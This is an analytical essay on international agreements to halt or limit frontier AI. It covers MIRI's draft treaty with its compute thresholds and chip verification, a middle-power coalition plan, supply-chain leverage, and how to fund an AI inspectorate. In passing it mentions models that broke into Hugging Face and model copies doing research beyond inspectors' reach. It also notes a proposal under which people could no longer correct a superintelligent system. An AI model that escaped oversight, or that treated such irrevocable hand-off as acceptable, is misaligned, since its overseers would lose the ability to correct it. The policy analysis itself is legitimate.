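A country that refuses to join would need AI chips, and the supply chain depends on a few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, using machines that only ASML sells, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the specialised memory. Members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. The chips that outsiders already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders might still rent computing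 from a member's data centre, but inspectors there would watch for banned training.

The draft also tries to stop researchers from moving to countries outside the agreement to continue banned work. It bars members from funding, teaching, hosting or equipping such research anywhere, and MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they leave for a non-member country. Countries that join get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and the poorer ones also get technical help. Those that refuse face bans on their AI services, sanctions and possibly sabotage.

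This argument is persuasive for a country that has few chips today. It is much less persuasive for one that already has large data centres, and MIRI accepts that such countries must join. The argument also depends on China being in the coalition. China is building its own supply chain, so if it stayed out, it would be the holdout best able to do without the United States and its allies. MIRI concedes that even with China, a pause that does not cover the whole world cannot remove the risk entirely.

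Monitoring countries outside the agreement costs money, and the first members pay the most. If twenty countries matter and monitoring each outsider costs one unit a year, two members would pay nine units each, while ten members would pay one unit each. Every country would therefore like the others to join first, which is another form of free riding. MIRI expects small states to hesitate most, because the expense is large for their economies and they start with little intelligence capacity. It wants the United States, China and other major economies to pay for the monitoring early on. These countries already spy on each other's AI projects, so the extra expense may be smaller for them than it looks.

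### Better methods and the compute limits

A limit on computing weakens as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, based on an existing estimate. A month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but says that different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

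The table below shows how long it would take before a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained with 10²⁴, the most the draft allows. The last column assumes that the research rules slow progress to a third of its pace. Aaron Scher guesses in a post for MIRI that progress might slow this much if the 500 most important researchers stopped.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years at full pace | Years at a third of the pace |
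|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Even on the most favourable line, the limit would lose most of its force well before a halt of several decades ended. The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. That is their main reason for restricting research, which they say they would rather not do.

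Yet the research rules are the least finished part of the design. Scher admits that the team has no good working definition of restricted research and has not settled how to verify that it has stopped. He cites early evidence that the chip rules would have blocked only about a third of recent innovations, because the rest needed less computing power than sixteen H100s. However, some methods must be shown to work at large scale before anyone can rely on them, and the list of approved methods would prevent such tests in monitored data centres.

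Scher also assumed that the research would be done by people, who are few enough to interview. He wrote in November 2025 that AI was not yet driving progress and that verification would be harder if it did. Eight months later, "Pacing the Frontier" warned that AI might soon do so. Inspectors can offer a human researcher asylum or another job, but they can do little about copies of a model working on private machines.

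Another of the draft's assumptions is out of date. The draft mainly controls training because existing models did not seem dangerous to run in August 2025. The models that broke into Hugging Face a year later would count as existing models if the agreement began now, so their owner could keep using them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can do catastrophic harm, governments must also control its use, which would require more invasive inspections.

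Some people who want a deal between the two powers would rather open research up than shut it down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the frontier data centres would publish their training and alignment methods. Safety researchers would learn faster and each side could see what the other was doing, but anyone outside the deal could see it too. Whether to open research up or shut it down depends largely on whether stronger models can safely help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be an irresponsible gamble.

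### Hidden chips and military sites

Very large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses as much power as a small city, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. According to the paper, it is unclear whether they could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and finding one with fewer than 100 would probably be hard.

Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the search. He thinks this is probably low enough not to be a major concern, though he says it is hard to predict. But half a million chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days, and 10,000 could do it in about four months. The agreement is protected because hidden chips would be scattered, and whoever gathered them would need a lot of electricity, about 350 megawatts for half a million chips before cooling. A careful cheat would probably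 stay near 1,000 chips, which would pass the legal limit in twelve days but need about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, or less with better methods.

Military and intelligence data centres create a further gap. Many are big enough to fall under the rules, and their owners will not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft allows for less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but a government that meant to cheat would choose one of those sites. Devices on each chip that report what it is doing might solve this, but secure ones would take two to five years to develop, by the paper's estimate. Until they exist, the draft would require any chips that nobody can verify to be switched off, which a defence ministry would be very reluctant to accept.

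After a long halt, the members might also know little about what a secret project could achieve. Scher mentions a supervised "shadow" project that would use about as many chips as a secret project might have. He is torn about it because the members would be doing the dangerous research themselves to measure the danger.

### Two governments over the rest

Any member's training run above 10²² operations would need approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. Either country could therefore block a run by a French university or an Indian company. The two countries could also amend the agreement by themselves. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote on changes.

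Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects where power over AI already lies, and that a small Council can react quickly. They also expect strong states to join only if the terms suit them, which would give those states some bargaining power at the start. Both points are fair, but a weaker country would get little from either. The paper models its two-member Council on the much larger board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 member states.

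The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because its training limits are the same for everyone. They would restrict the United States most, since it has the most computing power and could no longer use it to train larger models. India's complaint about "atomic apartheid" would have less force against limits that also bound the great powers, but it would apply fully to who enforces them.

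Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The paper grants that the rules could be abused but argues that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but a country that doubts this would see no benefit to justify the surveillance.

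### If a great power leaves

A member can withdraw with twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues have not found earlier treaties that require so much of a departing member. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

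A small state might comply, but the United States or China almost certainly would not, since a government that leaves to build superintelligence will want to keep its chips. Such a government could also move fast, because 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. If the members had destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The paper proposes leaving the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, even though this means less warning if a member defects.

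It also mentions stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out. Each power could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Plan A, which relies on ideas like these, would have the United States build new data centres in Mongolia and China build them in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. But a military that depended on those chips would give its main rival the power to switch them off, and hackers would also be tempted to attack any switch that worked in a crisis.

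### What only Washington and Beijing can do

So much frontier AI development happens in the United States and China that no other government can halt most of it. No third country can reassure either of them about the other. Swiss or Kenyan inspectors might be more neutral, but China will want its own people to inspect American data centres, and only the US government can let them in. The United States and China are also the only states able to put serious pressure on any large holdout, and the most likely to be able to afford the early monitoring.

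The United States and China do not control the whole chip supply chain, which also runs through the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Including Taiwan is especially difficult because China claims it and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to open its records, the technical body could not count new chips reliably, whatever the United States and China had agreed.

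## A coalition led by middle powers

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make products that every frontier AI project needs, so they might not have to wait for the United States and China to agree. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, is the fullest plan for using this leverage. It calls for a coalition of middle powers that would punish any state trying to build superintelligence, including the United States and China.

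### Why middle powers might act

The case starts from the claim that once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead can only grow. An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, concludes that a race between the great powers would then end in one of three ways. One country could gain decisive superiority over all the others. People could permanently lose control of the systems. Or a country that was falling behind could start a major war by attacking the leading country's AI programme while it still had the chance.

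Middle powers would do badly in every case, and none could compete in the race or make a great power stop. They could side with one great power and hope that it won, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, their patron would have to win the race, keep control of its systems and avoid a war. If each had an independent 60% chance, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Even then, a middle power would have no recourse if its patron later violated its sovereignty. Conjecture and ControlAI conclude that middle powers should unite to deter anyone from building superintelligence.

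The argument depends heavily on the doubtful claim that a lead can only grow. Followers can copy methods, and the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling quickly. If progress levelled off before AI could automate research, the paper forecasts a less predictable world with dangers such as new weapons and mass manipulation. Those dangers would be serious but would hardly justify economic war against the United States. The middle powers' losses would also vary a great deal. If an American company built an obedient superintelligence, Canadians might grow richer while their government lost nearly all its influence, which many voters would mind far less than extinction.

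### How the coalition would work

The agreement would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Signatories would not have to impose penalties until then, which is a sensible answer to free riding because a government could sign early without bearing the cost of penalties almost alone.

The population requirement would be harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia now have roughly 30% of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. They would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

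Members would accept inspection rules like those in the MIRI draft. Most middle powers host no frontier developer, so these rules would place little burden on them.

The trade rules would cost members much more. They would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict the AI services they buy from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version of this rule, which bars members from trading the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-members. But few businesses need those chemicals, whereas many European companies now rely on American AI models.

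If a country outside the coalition continued dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off economically. They would announce in advance which breach would trigger which step, and act together so that the target could not easily retaliate against a single member. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but few governments today would accept that a training run is an armed attack.

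Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to attract members as it grows, because staying outside would become a greater disadvantage. Eventually one great power might join to turn the coalition against its rival, which would then have strong reasons to follow. At first, though, a ban on selling ASML's most advanced machines to outsiders could hurt the United States more than China, which already cannot buy them, and reduce the American lead. Washington would probably conclude that the coalition was helping Beijing, whatever its members intended.

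The plan also has a timing problem. Economic pressure works best early, because a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence may accept enormous temporary losses to get there first. But other governments are least willing to impose sanctions while the danger still looks remote.

### What middle powers hold

ASML's machines are the most obvious source of leverage. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) think that ASML and the size of the European market give Europe "great leverage". But the Netherlands does not control the machines alone. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* explains that the German company Zeiss makes the optics and that an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source. American law also lets Washington control foreign products that rely on American technology. Europe and the United States could therefore each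 stop production, but either would lose by doing so.

The best evidence about this leverage comes from talks between 2022 and 2024, in which Washington pressed the Dutch to stop selling certain ASML machines to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints* studies the episode because nobody had tested whether middle powers can use their hold on a supply chain to influence a great power. In June 2023 the Dutch government agreed to restrict another class of machines, so the United States had used the Dutch position in the supply chain against China. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the Americans had brought their support for Ukraine into the talks, and the Dutch could expect little help from larger EU members, which were more worried about their car industries. One country negotiating alone is weak evidence about a coalition, but the Dutch were already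 in the EU, and membership did not protect them from American pressure.

Japan also holds strong positions in less famous parts of the chip supply chain. Companies such as JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print chips, according to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* credits Japan with 53% of the market for advanced photomasks, the stencils for printing chips, and two Japanese companies with 84% of the market for one group of furnaces. But American companies hold 90% of the market for another kind of heating tool, so Washington could retaliate in the same industry.

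Data-centre sites have mostly brought countries closer to the United States. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced American models, according to Chatham House. Talent gives countries less leverage because researchers can emigrate, and it may also be losing value. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that coding agents already made up much of the talent at frontier laboratories.

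| Resource | Main holders | What using it could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, with German optics | ASML's sales, American parts and security support |
| Processors and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Export income and American military protection |
| Photoresists, photomasks and other tools | Japan | Export income and the alliance with Washington |
| Large markets | European Union, Japan, India | Access to leading AI models; tariffs |
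| Data-centre sites and energy | United Arab Emirates, Norway | Investment, which could go elsewhere |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France | Staff who leave, and companies that follow them |
| Votes and legitimacy | India, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia | Little for a vote, more for enforcing the result |

How quickly a supply cut took effect would depend on who made it. If TSMC stopped deliveries, American developers would soon receive almost no new AI processors, whereas if ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had. Either way, existing data centres, most of which are in the United States, would keep running.

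During an embargo, the great powers would try to replace the lost suppliers and might succeed within several years, though it could take longer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* notes that even the United States still depends on other countries for chips after spending enormous sums on factories at home. An embargo could therefore delay the great powers, but probably not for the decades that a long halt might need.

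Governments would also have to direct private companies. *The Limits of Leverage* doubts that Western governments know how to do this and warns that founders might avoid a country that used its companies as weapons.

### Holding the members together

The plan is most vulnerable to offers and threats from the great powers to individual members. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". He thinks it is the only honest description of what it would take to pressure American development from outside, but that governments with such varied politics would not accept it.

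In the June interview, Leicht expected Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out of even a joint project to build a frontier model, because they were fairly satisfied with their own relations with Washington. A coalition that tried to stop American developers would ask far more of these countries. The United States could respond by imposing tariffs, reducing intelligence sharing, or withholding chips and coding agents. It may also make demands on unrelated subjects, as American officials did when they brought food safety standards into negotiations with Britain over a technology deal in December 2025.

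Many of the states with the best supply-chain positions have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter telling governments that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. If the draft reflects American policy, a coalition that withheld chip-making equipment from the United States would violate that policy.

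China could retaliate faster than the United States. The Next Web (2026) reports an assessment that Beijing could restrict exports of critical materials to Europe within weeks, while American pressure would work more slowly through design software and manufacturing tools. Chinese retaliation would also hurt some members more than others. The Centre for European Reform (2024) observed that Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf have important markets and production in China. A country that makes no chip equipment would have much less to lose.

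The country with the most leverage may be the hardest to keep in the coalition. Suppose ten members each value a successful ban at 100, and Dutch participation raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Dutch participation is then worth 20 to each member and 200 to the group. If the United States can impose a loss of 50 on the Netherlands for staying, the Dutch gain 30 by leaving, while the other nine members lose 180. Those nine could persuade the Dutch to stay by paying them a little over 30 in total. But if every government thought the danger a quarter as serious, Dutch participation would be worth only 50 to the group, the same as the loss the United States could impose, leaving no surplus to share.

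Conjecture and ControlAI want members to absorb retaliation together. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join. Compensating members for retaliation seems more promising, and the EU already has part of what this would require. After China boycotted Lithuanian goods over the name of Taiwan's office there, the EU created an instrument that lets it respond as a bloc to economic coercion of one member, as Innovation Origins explains. The coalition would need a similar instrument that also covered Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and members would have to be willing to use it against the United States.

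Military threats would be even harder to make believable. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but they can hardly threaten gradually larger nuclear strikes as a laboratory gets closer to superintelligence. They would also struggle to say exactly when research had become dangerous enough to justify a strike. Britain faces a further difficulty because its missiles come from a stock it shares with the United States. Supporters of the plan reply that economic pressure could slow the great powers while middle powers strengthened their forces. But rearming would take years, and many middle powers now rely for protection on the countries they would be arming against, so sabotage is a more plausible threat than open attack.

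All of this requires governments to believe the danger is very large. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti, the head of ControlAI, reports that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of extinction and called for binding limits, but concedes that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously. Miotti also asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and organise the international agreement. This is consistent with the middle-power plan, which is meant for a world where Washington refuses, but it suggests that the plan's supporters would much prefer American leadership.

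Governments might also join for economic reasons. Leicht suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that countries with a weak position in an AI-driven economy may want to slow AI down. Economic fear is probably easier to spread than fear of extinction, but it would hold a coalition together less well. Washington could ease a government's economic fears by offering it cheap access to the best American models, without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

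### Bargaining for access or building independence

In June 2026 an American export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The episode gave middle powers reason to worry about losing access to American models, a more immediate concern than superintelligence. Two rival strategies address this concern.

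Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers help the United States compete with China by hosting data centres and continuing to supply chips, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. If the United States refused them access, they should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, they could demand switches that would let them disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. They would also ask for superintelligence that refuses to help any country overpower them.

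This approach offers Washington something it wants, so governments could start on it now. Their threat to turn to China is less convincing, because American law applies to much of the equipment they would be selling. The main drawback for AI control is that the strategy speeds up American development. Forethought would request a pause if the United States were heading for total dominance, but expects that Washington might refuse. Under the final safeguard, as under Delaney's proposal for models that protect foreign governments, people could no longer correct the system. Forethought admits that this could involve "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI".

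Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea build enough shared capacity to keep a choice of suppliers. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where it matters who controls the system, and use government purchasing to create a market. They would keep working with American companies, and Brookings advises them not to use their supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because that would invite confrontation.

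This kind of independence would come slowly and be only partial. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Noetra, the Japanese project Brookings recommends building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, whose supply Washington controls, and expects to have its main robotics model around 2030. Independence would not restrain a frontier developer, but it would reduce the damage the United States could do by cutting off AI services, which would make a later threat from the coalition more believable.

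Leicht rejects much of both the prevention plan and the drive for independence. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he argues that countries which shut out American AI will fall steadily behind, and that they should trade sites and electricity for access while strengthening industries that AI developers need. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly want middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI. Leicht would have safety campaigners help these countries prepare for criminal misuse and economic disruption, and give up trying to influence American laboratories from outside. He thinks the EU's AI Act shows why, since its enforcement has been delayed repeatedly and companies can ask Washington for help whenever a rule becomes inconvenient.

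Leicht published that criticism in January, before the Hugging Face incident and the Finnish-Norwegian call. Governments have since shown more interest than he expected, but they have not used any of the leverage he thought they would be afraid to use. He also says little about a drawback of his alternative. The more a country's hospitals and factories rely on American models, the harder it becomes for its parliament to vote to ban imports of them.

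### What middle powers have put into law

A coalition that wanted to enforce limits abroad would need comparable limits at home, and few middle powers have them. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were legally binding. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were in binding law. They name the EU in their summary as the only jurisdiction that legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law.

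The prohibitions are poorly suited to banning superintelligence. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 90 forbid a particular use of AI, only 24 forbid a capability, and none takes effect at a set capability threshold. More than half specify no way to detect a breach. Only four provisions call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in New South Wales and one in India. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

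South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April and had no provision that met the study's criteria. Five months after the withdrawal, its leader signed the call for mandatory testing.

These counts describe legal texts as of 30 July, and the study leaves out defence and national security. Practice can be stricter than the texts. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But a coalition needs rules that outsiders can see and compare, and unwritten pressure from a ministry would not reassure a rival. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps without waiting for an international agreement. That seems right, since Canada can give its testing institute legal powers without any great power's consent.

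### Starting, sustaining or supporting a regime

Middle powers could start a binding regime among themselves. They could adopt common limits on training, require developers to report incidents, and give their testing bodies power to act. A country that hosts an American data centre could also ask for inspection rights as part of a deal for access to the models. The company might refuse, but the request would be far less provocative than an embargo.

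Middle powers probably could not sustain a regime that both great powers opposed. The states with the most leverage depend heavily on American protection, and each would expect some of the others to give way. Large countries that could supply the population the coalition lacks may also prefer to stay uncommitted. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how India, Singapore and South Korea gain influence by delaying, aligning selectively and mediating between rival systems. They could hardly continue doing so inside a coalition that was sanctioning both sides. A disaster might change these calculations by making governments much more afraid, but it might come too late.

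The prospects improve sharply if even one great power wants limits. If Washington were willing and Beijing hesitant, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could restrict supplies to China with American backing, as some of them already do. If Beijing were willing and Washington hesitant, the same three could make refusal more damaging to the United States, though at much greater risk to themselves. If both were willing, middle powers could provide chip records and inspectors from neither country. South Korea and Singapore might then be more useful as mediators than as enforcers.

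A conditional treaty would let middle powers prepare for any of these openings. Governments could sign early, apply the domestic rules immediately, and delay the embargo until enough others had joined to meet the coalition's threshold. Washington could still threaten the early signatories, but it would have less reason to punish a country for inspecting its own data centres than for cutting off American chips.

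## Dividing money, votes and benefits

Governments that signed a conditional treaty would still have to agree on who pays, who votes and who gets the benefits. Countries have split the cost of international inspectorates for decades, so they know how to divide money, but inspection would be a small part of the cost of joint control of AI.

Someone has to pay for an inspectorate's staff and equipment, and for research on alignment and verification. Countries would also give up some economic growth or military advantage by holding back, and some would face retaliation. A budget covers only the inspectors and the research, because the organisation receives no bill for a product that a company never launched or a tariff that a rival imposed.

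Restraint could cost countries much more than inspection. If it lowered American output by 0.1%, the United States would lose about $30 billion a year, sixty times the budget of a $500 million inspectorate. Nobody can observe how fast an economy would have grown without restraint, so a government that wanted concessions could exaggerate its losses. A country's share of the budget may also differ greatly from its share of the cost of restraint. The Netherlands pays about 1.3% of the UN's regular budget, but it would bear a far larger share of the cost of an embargo on chip-making machines.

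### The United Nations scale

The UN charges its members according to their capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the rates for 2025 to 2027. The UN starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over several years and adjusted for foreign debt. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the UN then reduces the income it counts by 80% of the percentage gap. A country at half the average has only 60% of its national income counted. Richer countries make up the difference. No country pays more than 22% of the budget or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each.

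The 22% limit helps only the United States. China is close behind at 20.004%, while India, with more people than either, pays 1.106%.

The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a larger share of the UN's peacekeeping budget than of its regular budget. According to United Nations figures for 2025, the United States pays 26.2% of the peacekeeping budget and China 23.8%, each about 19% more than its regular share. Only these five states can veto a peacekeeping mission, so the UN already has a rule under which states with special powers pay extra.

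The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, adapt the UN's regular scale to their own memberships. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center (2025), the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) and the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025).

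| Body | Budget charged to members | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2025 | $3.5 billion | 22% | 20.0% | 6.9% |
| IAEA, 2026 | €439 million | About 25% | About 19% | About 7% |
| OPCW, 2026 | €80 million | 22% | 20.2% | 7.0% |

Nuclear inspections and related verification work account for about €172 million of the IAEA figure. Many poorer members used to pay a reduced rate for this work, a discount the agency has spent about two decades phasing out. The last large group with a discount now pays 88% of its normal rate, and 32 richer members cover the rest.

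At the OPCW, 31 members pay €800 each, including Sierra Leone, which also signed the Paris Declaration on AI. A state that has chemical weapons to destroy must also repay some of the cost of checking that it destroys them. OPCW (2025) expects only about €248,000 from these repayments in 2026, because the declared stockpiles are gone. The rule is still a useful precedent for AI because it bases what states pay on the hazard they create as well as on their wealth.

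### When the largest payers are late

An inspectorate can divide its dues fairly and still run short of money if members don't pay on time. At an IAEA board meeting in June 2026, European governments said they were deeply concerned that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August (EU, *Financial situation of the IAEA*, 2026). More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's dues. In another statement, the EU put unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total.

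In the Korea Times article *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, nuclear safeguards specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann blame the crisis on the United States and China, which are due to pay about 45% of the agency's budget and have increasingly paid late. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time. A member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears, and there is no other penalty, so a government can withhold a lot of money before it faces any consequence.

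Late payment would be a more serious problem for an AI inspectorate than for the IAEA, which spends much of its effort on countries that pay little of its budget. AI inspectors would work mostly in the United States and China, and either government could weaken the inspections by paying late, without refusing an inspector entry. The members could protect the inspectorate by requiring payment a year in advance or by building a large reserve. OPCW members have agreed to maintain a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, which would cover only about half of one year's American contribution.

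Large contributors can also limit inspections by holding down the budget. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) supported an OPCW budget with no nominal growth. The approved budget pays for 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2026, down from the usual 241 a year before the pandemic. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) objected to the reduction. The OPCW plans to return to 241 in 2027, so the cut may be temporary. But the number of AI data centres is growing quickly, and an inspectorate with a fixed budget would check a smaller share of them each year.

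Governments often supplement an international agency's tight budget with voluntary payments to programmes they like. Carlson and Tilemann warn that this can give donors too much influence over the IAEA's priorities. In an AI inspectorate, the United States might offer to pay for more inspections in China, and China for more in the United States. Both offers would add useful inspections, but no government would have the same reason to pay for inspections in a third country.

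### Paying poorer states to comply

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, goes further than the two inspectorates because its members also share the cost of obeying the rules. Since the early 1990s, industrialised countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries replace banned chemicals in products such as refrigerators. The fund's executive committee has seven members from each group. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can control the money alone.

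Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund helped by giving poorer governments a reason to join the treaty and the means to comply. It also helped that companies found affordable substitutes and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside.

Donors have become less generous. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion for three years, a record according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35*. During the negotiations in Kigali over funding for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The rest is left over from earlier funding, which suggests that some countries could not spend what they already had. The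 gap between the panel's estimate and the final sum may therefore overstate the shortage.

A similar fund for AI could compensate a smaller country that closed a data centre or suffered retaliation for enforcing the rules. It could not pay for restraint by the United States and China, which have the most to give up and are also the largest contributors to almost everything else.

The new Montreal money, $120 million a year, could achieve more by building expertise. Divided among the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, it would give each about $1 million a year, enough for a small team to test models and report incidents. This would pay for the regional access to trusted evaluation that the leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call requested but did not offer to fund.

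A fund also needs to know whether recipients are complying. At Kigali, the parties discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because scientists had measured more of it in the atmosphere than countries had reported emitting. The parties agreed only to encourage more data sharing and ask for further analysis. Scientists could not detect under-reported AI chips by measuring the atmosphere, so an AI fund would probably have to make payments conditional on inspections.

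### Dividing $500 million

Suppose an AI inspectorate cost $500 million a year, roughly the IAEA's assessed budget. Its members could divide the bill by the UN scale, by GDP or by each country's share of AI computing power. The table shows what five countries would pay.

| Country | UN scale | GDP | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110 million | $130 million | $375 million |
| China | $100 million | $85 million | $75 million |
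| Canada | $12.7 million | $10 million | About $4.5 million |
| Estonia | $225,000 | $200,000 | Close to zero |
| Rwanda | $15,000 | $60,000 | Close to zero |

The GDP column uses rough shares of world output in 2025 at market exchange rates: 26% for the United States, 17% for China, 2% for Canada, 0.04% for Estonia and 0.012% for Rwanda. For computing power, the table uses the American and Chinese shares given earlier, 75% and 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the six other members of the G7 together held the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The table gives Canada a sixth of the six countries' total, or about 0.9% of the world total, though its real share may be quite different.

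Every country except the United States would pay least if contributions were based on computing power. The United States would pay more than three times its UN rate and would almost certainly refuse. If it did, the remaining options would be the UN scale and GDP. The United States and Rwanda would both prefer the UN scale, because it caps the largest contribution and gives poor countries a discount. China, Canada and Estonia would pay less under GDP.

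These savings are small, though, so the three governments might accept the UN scale to avoid months of argument. China could even prefer to pay more, because a large contribution would support its claim to senior posts and a greater say in the rules.

The best argument for basing contributions on computing power is that the countries creating most of the hazard should pay for monitoring it. Paying would not slow them down much, since the American bill would be about $350 a year for each H100 or equivalent, roughly 1% of the chip's purchase price. A country could reduce its bill by hiding chips, which is what inspectors most need to prevent, but the saving would add little to the military reasons for hiding them. Negotiators would also have to decide who pays for a cluster that an American company owns in the United Arab Emirates.

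A bigger objection is that the United States would supply three-quarters of the money. If it stopped paying, the inspectorate would have to close within months. The UN scale limits this danger because no state pays more than 22%.

As a compromise, members could start from the UN scale and charge extra to any state with a veto, as the UN does for peacekeeping. If the inspectorate answered to a two-power Executive Council like the one in MIRI's draft, the United States would pay about $131 million at its 2025 peacekeeping rate and China about $119 million, which together is half the budget. That is a reasonable charge for controlling the organisation, but the inspectorate would need a reserve of about $250 million before it started work so that it could survive a year without either payment.

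### Owning AI jointly

An inspectorate makes every country safer, including those that pay nothing. But the members of a jointly owned AI developer could keep much of the benefit for themselves, so governments are far more willing to spend on one. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing. That is 250 times what the OPCW's members together pay in a year to control chemical weapons.

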